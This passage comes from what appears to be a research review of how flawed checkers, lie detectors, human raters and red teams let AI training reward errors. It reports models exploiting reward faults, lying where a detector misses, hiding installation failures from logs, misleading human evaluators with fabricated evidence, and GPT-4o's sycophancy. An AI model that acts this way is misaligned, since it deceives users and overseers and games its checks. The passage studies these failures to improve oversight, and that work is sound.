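Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to outputs containing the trigger. A positive value means outputs with the trigger are more accurate than average. They then trained a separate OLMo model for each of 51 short trigger phrases, using a checker that approved any output containing the phrase.

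Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs before training and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The trained model repeated its instructions endlessly and scored 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. Its use faded, and the model reached 89%, close to the result with a sound checker. The reward for correct answers had become the dominant influence before the model used the phrase often enough to depend on it. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually spread and caused plateaus, even when they were rare at the start.

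The average error rate predicted little of this. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues took the checker that approved near-misses on both sides of the true answer and restricted it to approving those on one side. The restricted checker approved fewer wrong answers at the start of training, yet the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A probable reason is that it rewarded the models for consistently guessing too high, or too low.

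A fault can also be harmless because the model never encounters it. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python", so it learned as if the checker had no fault. The models also didn't learn to exploit the "python" fault when it was active only half the time.

When a perfect checker was used at every tenth step, models that would have plateaued improved later instead. Preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so accuracy recovered but the rewarded habit remained.

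These results held across several training algorithms and repeated runs, and the main pattern also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the faults were artificial, and the same fault usually applied to every problem. Such a fault is easier to learn than a gap in the tests for one problem.

### Faults in a real test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults that nobody had planted. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems that developers use to train models, with about three tests per problem. MBPP+ later added about a hundred automatically generated tests to each. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, rewarding some for passing the original tests and others for passing the additional ones. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the standard for judging it.

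About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones, and models trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new problems, though, the models trained on the additional tests were only 0.20 points more accurate, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a gap below 1.5 points as acceptably small.

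The accepted errors persisted but did not become more common. They made up 14.5% of approved programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to separate from chance. Two other small models gave similar results, except that the share fell slightly in one. Zhang then trained those two models for 800 steps, twice as long as before, and again found no increase. The evidence is weak for one of the two, because the experiment would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

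Training with this checker could have made errors more common. In about 12% of the groups with at least one approved program, every approved program failed the additional tests, so all of the positive advantage went to apparent errors. But when Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models, they already produced the same kinds of wrong output. The trained models also did not converge on a single mistake. For the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models were already making and did not introduce new ones.

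The growth equation suggests why. Wrong programs for different problems probably have little in common, so no single adjustment to the shared parameters makes all of them more likely. Writing "python", by contrast, earned a reward on every problem.

The additional tests also have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 of the first model's approved programs that had failed the additional tests, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as a defective test or a time limit. The experiment therefore compares two imperfect test suites, on small models and for short training runs. It is good evidence that a test suite that misses some errors can be fairly harmless, but larger models might still exploit the gaps.

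Other overseers with faults that nobody planted have done much more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve anything beginning like a chain of reasoning. A model trained against it produced only the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The judge was the same in all ten runs, so whether the model found the weakness must have depended on chance.

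Their synthesis of 58 studies similarly concludes that an error does harm mainly if the model can find and reproduce it. Systematic errors that a model can't trigger still do some harm. When researchers replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers, for instance, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. This evidence covers a narrow range of models, though, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

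### Deception and the catch rate

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) deliberately varied the overseer's catch rate. Their overseer combined simulated raters with a lie detector, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether an answer is deceptive. They built a dataset of 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts information in the prompt.

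The raters nearly always preferred the truthful answer when the detector flagged a lie, but they preferred the lie about 73% of the time when the detector missed it. This represents people who like a pleasing falsehood until somebody points it out. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. Accepted errors therefore scored higher than correct answers, whereas the checkers in the earlier experiments scored both the same.

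The researchers used these preferences to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. With GRPO, the model wrote eight new answers to each prompt and a reward model scored them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other than it was under an earlier version of the model. The model writes no new answers during DPO training, so it gets no feedback on how the overseer would judge the answers it would write.

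With GRPO, deception rose abruptly once the detector's catch rate fell below a threshold somewhere between 60% and 75%, depending partly on the reward model. A model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies gave deceptive answers 8% of the time, while one trained with a detector that caught 57% did so 93% of the time. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the catch rate fell. It was 15% at a catch rate of 82% and stayed below 25% at the catch rates the researchers considered realistic.

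The size of the GRPO effect is surprising if we assume that the catch rate stayed the same. At a catch rate of c, the average lie in the original dataset is worth

−1 × c + 2 × (1 − c) = 2 − 3c.

On average, a lie is worth less than the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. At a catch rate of 57%, the average lie is worth about 0.3, compared with 1 for the truth, so a model telling typical lies would have done better to be honest. But the trained model's lies weren't typical. The detector used in training caught very few of them, and an uncaught lie was worth twice as much as the truth. A catch rate measured before training was therefore inaccurate for the trained model.

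Cundy and Gleave suggest that GRPO led to more deception than DPO because the model received feedback on its own attempts and could learn which lies earned a high reward. DPO shows the model only one pair of answers per prompt, which makes it harder to learn what separates caught lies from uncaught ones. With a more accurate reward model, GRPO left the model mostly deceptive up to a catch rate of about 75%, instead of about 60%. This may be because the better reward model also reproduced the overseer's blind spots more faithfully.

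The outcome also depended on how strongly training penalized the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. At a catch rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were uncaught lies. The earlier version was mostly honest in this experiment, so staying close to it helped keep the model honest.

The exact thresholds probably depend on this one dataset and on simulated raters that prefer deceptive answers. Additional tests on models with one and three billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Still, the experiment gives a reason to be wary of a moderately good detector. When the detector caught 57% of the lies in the original data, GRPO still produced a model that lied almost all the time.

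### Do errors gather where reviewers are weakest?

Bowkis and colleagues apply their argument about training on human approval to AI systems that do alignment research. They expect the mistakes in this research to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and think they may become harder to spot as training continues. The paper reports no experiments, but the experiments on checkers and detectors test much of its reasoning.

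Part of the argument is arithmetic. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the overseer caught 90% of the 100 A errors and 5% of the 100 B errors. If training eliminates errors at those same rates, 10 A errors and 95 B errors remain. B errors have become slightly rarer, but their share of all errors has risen from 50% to 90%. With the same abilities, the overseer now catches 13% of all errors instead of 47.5%.

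This weaker form of concentration only requires training to correct A errors more effectively than B errors, so it can occur even if B errors are never rewarded. The stronger form, in which training makes B errors more common, requires something the model can learn to reproduce.

Three of the experiments support the stronger form. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, the checker would have caught about 57% of the wrong answers in the model's starting mixture. After training, it caught fewer than 1% of the model's wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern with near-misses, where the checker eventually approved almost every wrong answer. In Cundy and Gleave's GRPO experiment, the model moved towards lies that the detector missed, even though most lies in the data weren't worth the risk of being caught. But their scoring system also gave extra reward for uncaught lies, so the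 experiment can't show how much the model's lies would concentrate among those the detector misses if approved lies and approved truths earned the same reward.

Zhang's results support the claim that unpenalized errors persist through training, but not that they become more common. The accepted errors were there from the beginning and made up roughly the same share of approved programs throughout. Random misses don't support the claim that errors become more common either, because the checker is equally likely to miss every kind of wrong answer before and after training.

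Evidence from less clear-cut tasks is thinner. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which language models judged medical answers against lists of criteria. During training against a weak judge, the judge credited the model with meeting additional criteria, and the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. This is close to what Bowkis and colleagues predict and suggests that the effect depends on how good the reviewer is.

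Some of the decline in catch rates may occur because more capable models make mistakes that are harder to recognize, rather than because of training against the overseer. Gupta and Joshi also cite a test in which a checker without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones, although nobody had trained the models to satisfy the checker.

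All of these overseers were programs or models, while Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with people reviewing research. They acknowledge that many of the errors current models make on complex research are still fairly easy to catch. A human reviewer might also become suspicious on seeing that every answer has started to begin with "Certainly", which a fixed checker can't do. But a strange habit is easier to notice than a plausible mistake, and experiments with fixed checkers can't show how often people would notice plausible mistakes.

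## Human raters: what preference data leave out

A fixed checker's verdict depends only on the output, but a human rater's also depends on what the rater assumes about events they couldn't see, and on whether they have the time and knowledge to judge what they could see.

### Judging an agent by its log

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands to finish a task, then leave the rater a short log to read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a model in this situation. Let s be everything that happened, and o the part that the rater observes, such as the log. Different events can produce the same log, so the rater has to guess. Lang and colleagues describe the guess as a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that the rater gives to each possible course of events s′ after reading o. If G(s′) is the true value of s′, the rater's estimate is

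G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′),

summing over every possible s′.

The rater usually prefers the log they estimate to be more valuable, and chooses more consistently when the two estimates are further apart. Given enough comparisons, a reward model learns these estimates, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Standard RLHF treats the estimates as true values, so training favors whatever looks best to the rater on average. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same preferences.

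When the estimate G_obs exceeds the true value G, Lang and colleagues call the difference the overestimation error. When it falls short, they call the difference the underestimation error. They average each error over everything an agent does, then compare the agent that looks best to the rater with an agent that is truly best. The agent that looks best shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error than the truly best agent and the rater values it more. It shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true value. In their example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending an entire weekly meeting with an advisor on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

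Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same log, an agent that looks best without being best must have a larger overestimation error than the best agent, a smaller underestimation error, or both. This is because an agent's apparent value minus its true value equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The agent that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best agent, so this difference must be larger for it.

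### Two installations

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to install CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips. The agent can install it normally, skip the installation, or install it with an added instruction that discards error messages. A failed installation with its errors discarded leaves the same log as skipping the installation.

We can see how this goes wrong with some made-up values. Suppose that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 and skipping is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the log reports it and −8 if it doesn't, because the user then won't know that something needs fixing. Installing normally has a true value of

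0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3,

and discarding the errors has a true value of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1.

When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater assigns probability p to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − p to its never having tried. The rater therefore values such a log at −8p, and discarding errors appears to be worth 5 − 4p, which is more than 3 whenever p is below one half. If p is 0.25, discarding errors looks worth 4 when it is really worth 1, and RLHF teaches the agent to hide its failures, which is called deceptive inflation.

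A more suspicious rater would avoid this mistake, but suspicion can cause others. In the second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. The default log shows only errors, so a successful installation leaves no trace. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but gives the rater a long output they would rather not see. Suppose installation works nine times in ten, and success is worth 10 with the default log and 7 with the detailed one. Skipping the installation is worth 0, and so is a failure, which always appears in the log. The rater's trust is the probability they assign to a successful installation when the default log shows no errors.

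| | True value | Apparent value at 50% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install, default log | 9.0 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Install, detailed log | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Skip | 0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

A rater with 50% trust prefers the agent that produces a detailed log. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 2.7 points of real value to prove that it did the work. A rater with 90% trust prefers an agent that installs nothing. The default installation doesn't look best at any level of trust, because it leaves a silent log only nine times in ten, while skipping the installation always leaves one.

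Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents on both tasks. In the CUDA task, the agents began hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy task, the switch between detailed logging and skipping matched the predictions in all but four cases. The environments were tiny and the raters were simulated, but the mechanism requires only a log that omits something.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

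If the developers knew what the rater believed, they could attribute the approval to the events the rater had in mind. For example, the rater with 50% trust thinks there is an even chance that a silent log means NumPy was installed, and values that log at 5. If the developers also know that skipping the installation is worth nothing, they can infer that the rater values a successful one at 10. They can then reward the agent for installing NumPy and not for skipping it, even though the rater can't tell the two apart.

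Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounts for the rater's beliefs, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four test cases. The other version chose the best action in three, although the researchers attributed one of those results to luck.

The remaining failure came from the CUDA task. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors, so the feedback reveals only an average of the two values. An absurdly high value for success with the errors discarded would fit the data, as long as the value of ordinary success was low enough to balance it. More generally, feedback can't distinguish G from G + D if

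Σ B(s′ | o) × D(s′) = 0 for every observation o,

where D is any change in value that a different reward function could produce. This is the problem of two worlds with the same record again, and here it remains even when the developers know exactly what the rater was thinking. If no such D exists, Lang and colleagues show that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values.

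Real beliefs are much harder to specify. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that somebody has to write down the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. Lang and Forré had already proposed a way around this, which assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works, and that a capable AI model represents those features internally. Developers would give the model only what the rater saw and fit a simple score, computed from the model's internal representation, to the rater's feedback. They would then apply the same score to the model's representation of the full record. If the rater approved a log because it seemed to show a working program, the score would reward working programs, so it would give no credit when the full record showed that the program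 had crashed.

When the rater never saw the evidence, Lang and Forré's proposal differs from ordinary RLHF mainly in that the reward model is given no more than the rater saw while it learns from the rater's feedback. That seems easy to try. The proposal is harder to carry out when the rater saw the evidence but didn't understand it, because developers then need a model that misunderstands it in the same way. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a version from partway through training, which might share the rater's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they report no experiments.

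The proposal also requires raters to recognize every kind of problem at least some of the time. If a rater catches invented citations in short answers but misses them in long ones, the ratings of short answers may be enough to train the score to treat invented citations as bad. But if the rater has never recognized an invented citation, the ratings provide no information about them, however accurately the developers model the rater's beliefs.

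### Wrong answers that become more convincing

The best-known experiment on human raters, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether raters could use the evidence they were given. It compared their judgments of a model's answers from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known solutions.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Ten computer science or electronic engineering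 students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write tests and run the code. In both tasks, the evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

Human judgments were too expensive to use during training, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the questions, they trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the rule's results matched human judgments almost as well as two people's judgments matched each other.

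After training, the evaluators approved more answers in all three experiments, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

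The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which problems it failed. In the first experiment, the catch rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Wen and colleagues checked whether errors rose because a few evaluators were gullible or because evaluators tried less hard. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first experiment, 76% in the second and 90% in the third. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

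Training changed the answers in ways that made the evaluators' usual checks less effective. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which was easy to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more believable evidence or quoted the passage selectively. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but tended to fail the evaluator's first test.

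When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute over missing evidence

Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the blog track of the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. While trying to build on the study, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

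They traced this to the training code, which kept fewer than 500 tokens of each story. They estimated that about 86 to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

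Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and told the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They also ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but withheld the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing stories explain most of the failure to learn. Unlike in the original setup, however, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so some of the original result must have depended on the older model or its prompts.

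The December 2025 version of the reanalysis included a reply from the original authors. They said the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to represent people who don't have time to check a long article. They hadn't prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, so they still considered the deception unintended. They added that common training software shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

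A reward model with no access to the story is a fair way to study an overseer who can't check anything, but it poorly represents ordinary RLHF, where the reward model is normally given at least the text that the answer is about. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the original paper doesn't mention these limits, so readers had no way to know that the question-answering result came from such an extreme case.

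Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human measurements. The human evaluators had the passage that the reward model lacked, yet they still approved more of the wrong answers. So missing evidence explains why training rewarded persuasion, but it doesn't fully explain why the persuasion worked on people. Lack of time may explain much of the rest. Reading a whole passage in three minutes would have required a speed of more than 1,000 words a minute, so most evaluators probably judged the argument after seeing only parts of the text.

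Accuracy rose to 72% in the corrected training run, but the remaining wrong answers could still be more convincing than before. Nobody has tested this. In the original experiment, people approved 70.2% of wrong answers, compared with 46.7% before training. If the same happened here, accepted errors would still fall slightly as a share of all answers, from about 24% (0.51 × 46.7%) to about 20% (0.28 × 70.2%). The model would be more useful overall, but evaluators would catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes.

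The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the study's code cut off the descriptions of roughly a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They didn't retrain the model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward checked only simple cases, which is an ordinary weakness, and the students who judged the programs could run them. But there were only ten students, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant.

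The two studies give good evidence that a model trained by an overseer that can barely check its answers can learn to give wrong answers that people also accept. They give weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the overseer has the relevant material. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80% and also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). However, that experiment measured how the model wrote, not whether its evaluators accepted more wrong answers.

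### Expertise, time and style

Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so their study can't show how well more capable raters would have done. Developers who want to hire experts first have to identify them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people judge whether the word "they" was singular or plural. Among crowdworkers who were native English speakers, self-described experts in the language were 68.5% accurate and the others 69.0%. A group of local students with relevant expertise scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. The paper suggests that the recruitment website hadn't made clear what it meant by expertise. The students may also have paid more attention, and the task was labelling language, not judging AI answers. Still, selecting these crowdworkers by their self-described expertise would not have improved accuracy.

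Experts don't provide a complete set of correct answers either. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication specialists each made 1,050 judgments about conversations. They mostly agreed, but disagreed often enough that the paper warns against treating their labels as the truth.

Time is another limit. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked annotators to compare outputs of deliberately varied quality. They preferred the better output in 66.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, and the median comparison took just under two minutes. Scoring outputs against detailed criteria took a median of nearly five minutes and was worse at recovering the intended order. The advantage of comparisons was similar across annotators' experience levels and working speeds. Extra time therefore doesn't help much if raters spend it on a less effective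 procedure. Even unlimited time may not be enough, as with the model-written summaries that Casper and colleagues discuss.

Some of these mistakes are random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between pairs of answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first found it much better, and in 58.6% of cases where they had found it slightly better. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models. This removes a lot of noise, and random noise does relatively little harm in training. But a rater who half-notices a subtle flaw may also express only a slight preference, so discarding slight preferences could remove some of the few signs that anyone noticed the flaw.

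The effect of style is more worrying, because a model can learn a style. In the 2026 study *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, people read comments on ableist language from a human annotator and an AI annotator. They agreed with the two about equally often when judging sentence by sentence, but when asked to choose an annotator overall, 43.9% preferred the AI and 23.4% preferred the human. The paper attributes this preference to the AI's style and structure. A reward model trained only on the overall choices would learn that the AI's comments were much better.

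Assertive wording may have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. Their own evaluators became less accurate and more confident. After the model was trained, they were more often 100% certain that a wrong answer to a reading question was right. For programs, the increase in mistaken approvals was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the evaluators knew that the problems were difficult. The trained model also gave better arguments and more convincing fabrications, so the effect of tone alone is unclear.

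A reward model can lose information that raters provided, so better raters wouldn't remove every gap in preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example in which most people preferred an answer with specific technical details, but the reward models gave a higher score to a vague answer that listed broad topics. The paper describes this as a common failure. Training can then reward an error that human raters would have caught.

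### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from a product's users, rather than from paid annotators, has already produced models that mislead people. Users usually judge an answer by whether they like it, and they rarely have a reason to check it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update within three days.

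OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control, and the user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

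The update passed most of the checks before its release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets for skills and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety tests | Met the company's standard, but focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some thought the behavior felt slightly off |

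The experts noticed something that the other checks had missed. Their impressions were OpenAI's only reason to delay the release, and it went ahead because the trial users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clearly the experts identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and created a messaging channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never became a formal finding. On either account,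 some testers recognized at least part of the error before release, but this neither changed the training nor stopped the launch.

The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the model and came back to it, and flattery improves both. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that trial users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. The thumbs-up reward was also based on what users liked, so the trial would have missed the same errors however many users took part.

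Users began complaining almost immediately after the release. One mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The user could tell the praise was undeserved because they already knew the idea was bad. Someone with a sincere business plan would have received similar encouragement and might well have clicked the thumbs-up button. Public complaints also let people compare many conversations and see that the praise was indiscriminate, which is hard to notice from a single reply.

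User ratings may not fully explain the update's behavior. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects on its behavior. OpenAI first changed those instructions, then restored an earlier version of the model. The update's obvious sycophancy had drawn attention to a milder form in that earlier version, which had already been in use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the earlier version as too sycophantic as well.

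OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and by letting concerns about behavior block a launch, even when user trials look good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The new tests should catch this error if it returns. Letting a tester's unease stop a release might also catch errors that nobody has written a test for, provided that somebody senses them.

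Sycophancy remains a problem in conversations where people have little to check an answer against. In a study of how people ask its Claude models for personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted by Simon Willison, May 2026).

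## Red-teaming and adversarial training: failures the testers do not find

OpenAI's safety tests for the GPT-4o update focused on malicious users, so they were unlikely to provoke the flattery that ordinary users saw within days. Many people would have recognized that failure if they had seen it, but a tester has to make a model fail before anyone can judge the failure, and some failures occur only in response to unusual inputs.

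Red teams search for inputs that make a model fail. In adversarial training, developers retrain the model on the failures that an overseer confirms, the testers attack the new version, and the cycle repeats.

An error enters the corrective data only if a tester provokes it and the overseer recognizes it. Suppose that one attempt provokes a particular kind of error with probability s, and that the overseer's catch rate for it is c. After n independent attempts, the chance that the data contain at least one example is

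1 − (1 − s × c)^n.

If testers make 5,000 attempts and the overseer catches 90% of the errors they provoke, an error that one attempt in a thousand provokes has a 98.9% chance of entering the data. If only one attempt in a million provokes it, the chance is 0.45%, and a perfect overseer would raise that to 0.5%. Better judgment therefore helps little when testers almost never provoke the error. The chance that an attempt provokes the error, s, also depends on who is testing, because testers differ in what they think of trying.

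### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to build a system that would never add an injury to a story. The definition covered deaths and any injury at least as bad as a cut or a bruise. One language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, scored how likely each continuation was to introduce an injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a threshold. The researchers, most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, chose a task that non-experts could judge.

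The classifier was the model being trained, and human contractors were the overseer. The first version learned from 166,210 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more. In a third round, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that suggested edits likely to lower the score. The researchers trained a new classifier after each round on every kind of example collected so far.

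Contractors were supposed to submit only passages they considered injurious, but labellers marked only 46% of the handwritten training examples and 62% of the tool-assisted ones as injurious. Even on a task this simple, apparent failures needed separate confirmation.

| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
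| Injuries missed in ordinary continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, but it made no visible difference on ordinary continuations that were not written to fool it. The researchers collected 100,033 ordinary continuations, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed very few of these. With two misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%, so a large improvement could have gone unnoticed. The miss rate was also low in large part because of a strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations.

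Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions. Ziegler and colleagues infer that most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start. Three rounds of attacks had not exposed them, so retraining had not removed them.

### What the contractors did not find

Most of the contractors' passages contained indirect injuries. In one of the worst examples against the final classifier, a character reaches the afterlife and sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died too. The researchers report in an appendix that one of them, after about an hour of attempts with the same tool, produced a passage that the classifier let through even though a character's heart explodes and he "died instantly".

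The contractors' instructions help explain the difference. The contractors had to lower the score while keeping the passage clearly violent, and the easiest way to do that was to write about mild or implied injuries. They did not have to find the worst injury they could get past the classifier. The researchers attributed their own results partly to different rules of thumb about what to try. The contractors therefore supplied many examples of the failures they tended to look for, and few or none of a much more obvious kind.

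This affects what we can conclude from the increase from 20 to 44 minutes. Suppose, with invented success rates, that a contractor makes one attempt every two minutes and tries only indirect injuries. If one attempt in ten succeeds, finding a failure takes 20 minutes on average. If training cuts the rate to one in 22, it takes 44 minutes. Suppose also that one in 30 attempts using an explicit death would succeed, both before and after training. Because the contractor never tries one, the measured time still rises from 20 to 44 minutes. A researcher who tried only explicit deaths at the same pace would find a failure in an hour on average, even after training.

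The actual evidence is less clear-cut. The researcher's hour was a single case, with no matching attempt on the first classifier, so explicit deaths may also have become harder to get through. When a researcher rated ten passages written against each classifier, without knowing which was which, those written against the later versions seemed somewhat milder. Training may have removed the more blatant failures, or contractors may have moved further towards borderline cases. The final labels also mistakenly lacked an "unsure" option, which allowed more borderline passages to count as successes. If only clear injuries had counted, the time might have more than doubled.

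The experiment supports calling the final classifier safer against people who search as these contractors did. It gives much weaker evidence that the classifier is safer against a determined person who searches differently, and no measurable evidence that it is safer in ordinary use. A developer who reports that a model has become harder to attack should therefore also report who attacked it and what they were looking for.

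### Testers who are weaker than the model

A tester's ability matters as well as their habits. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied this with AI models as the testers, because researchers can vary a model's ability much more easily than a person's. They tested more than 600 tester-target pairs, giving the tester up to 25 attempts to make the target comply with each of 50 harmful requests. The testers used methods that imitate human red-teamers, and a separate model judged the results. The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

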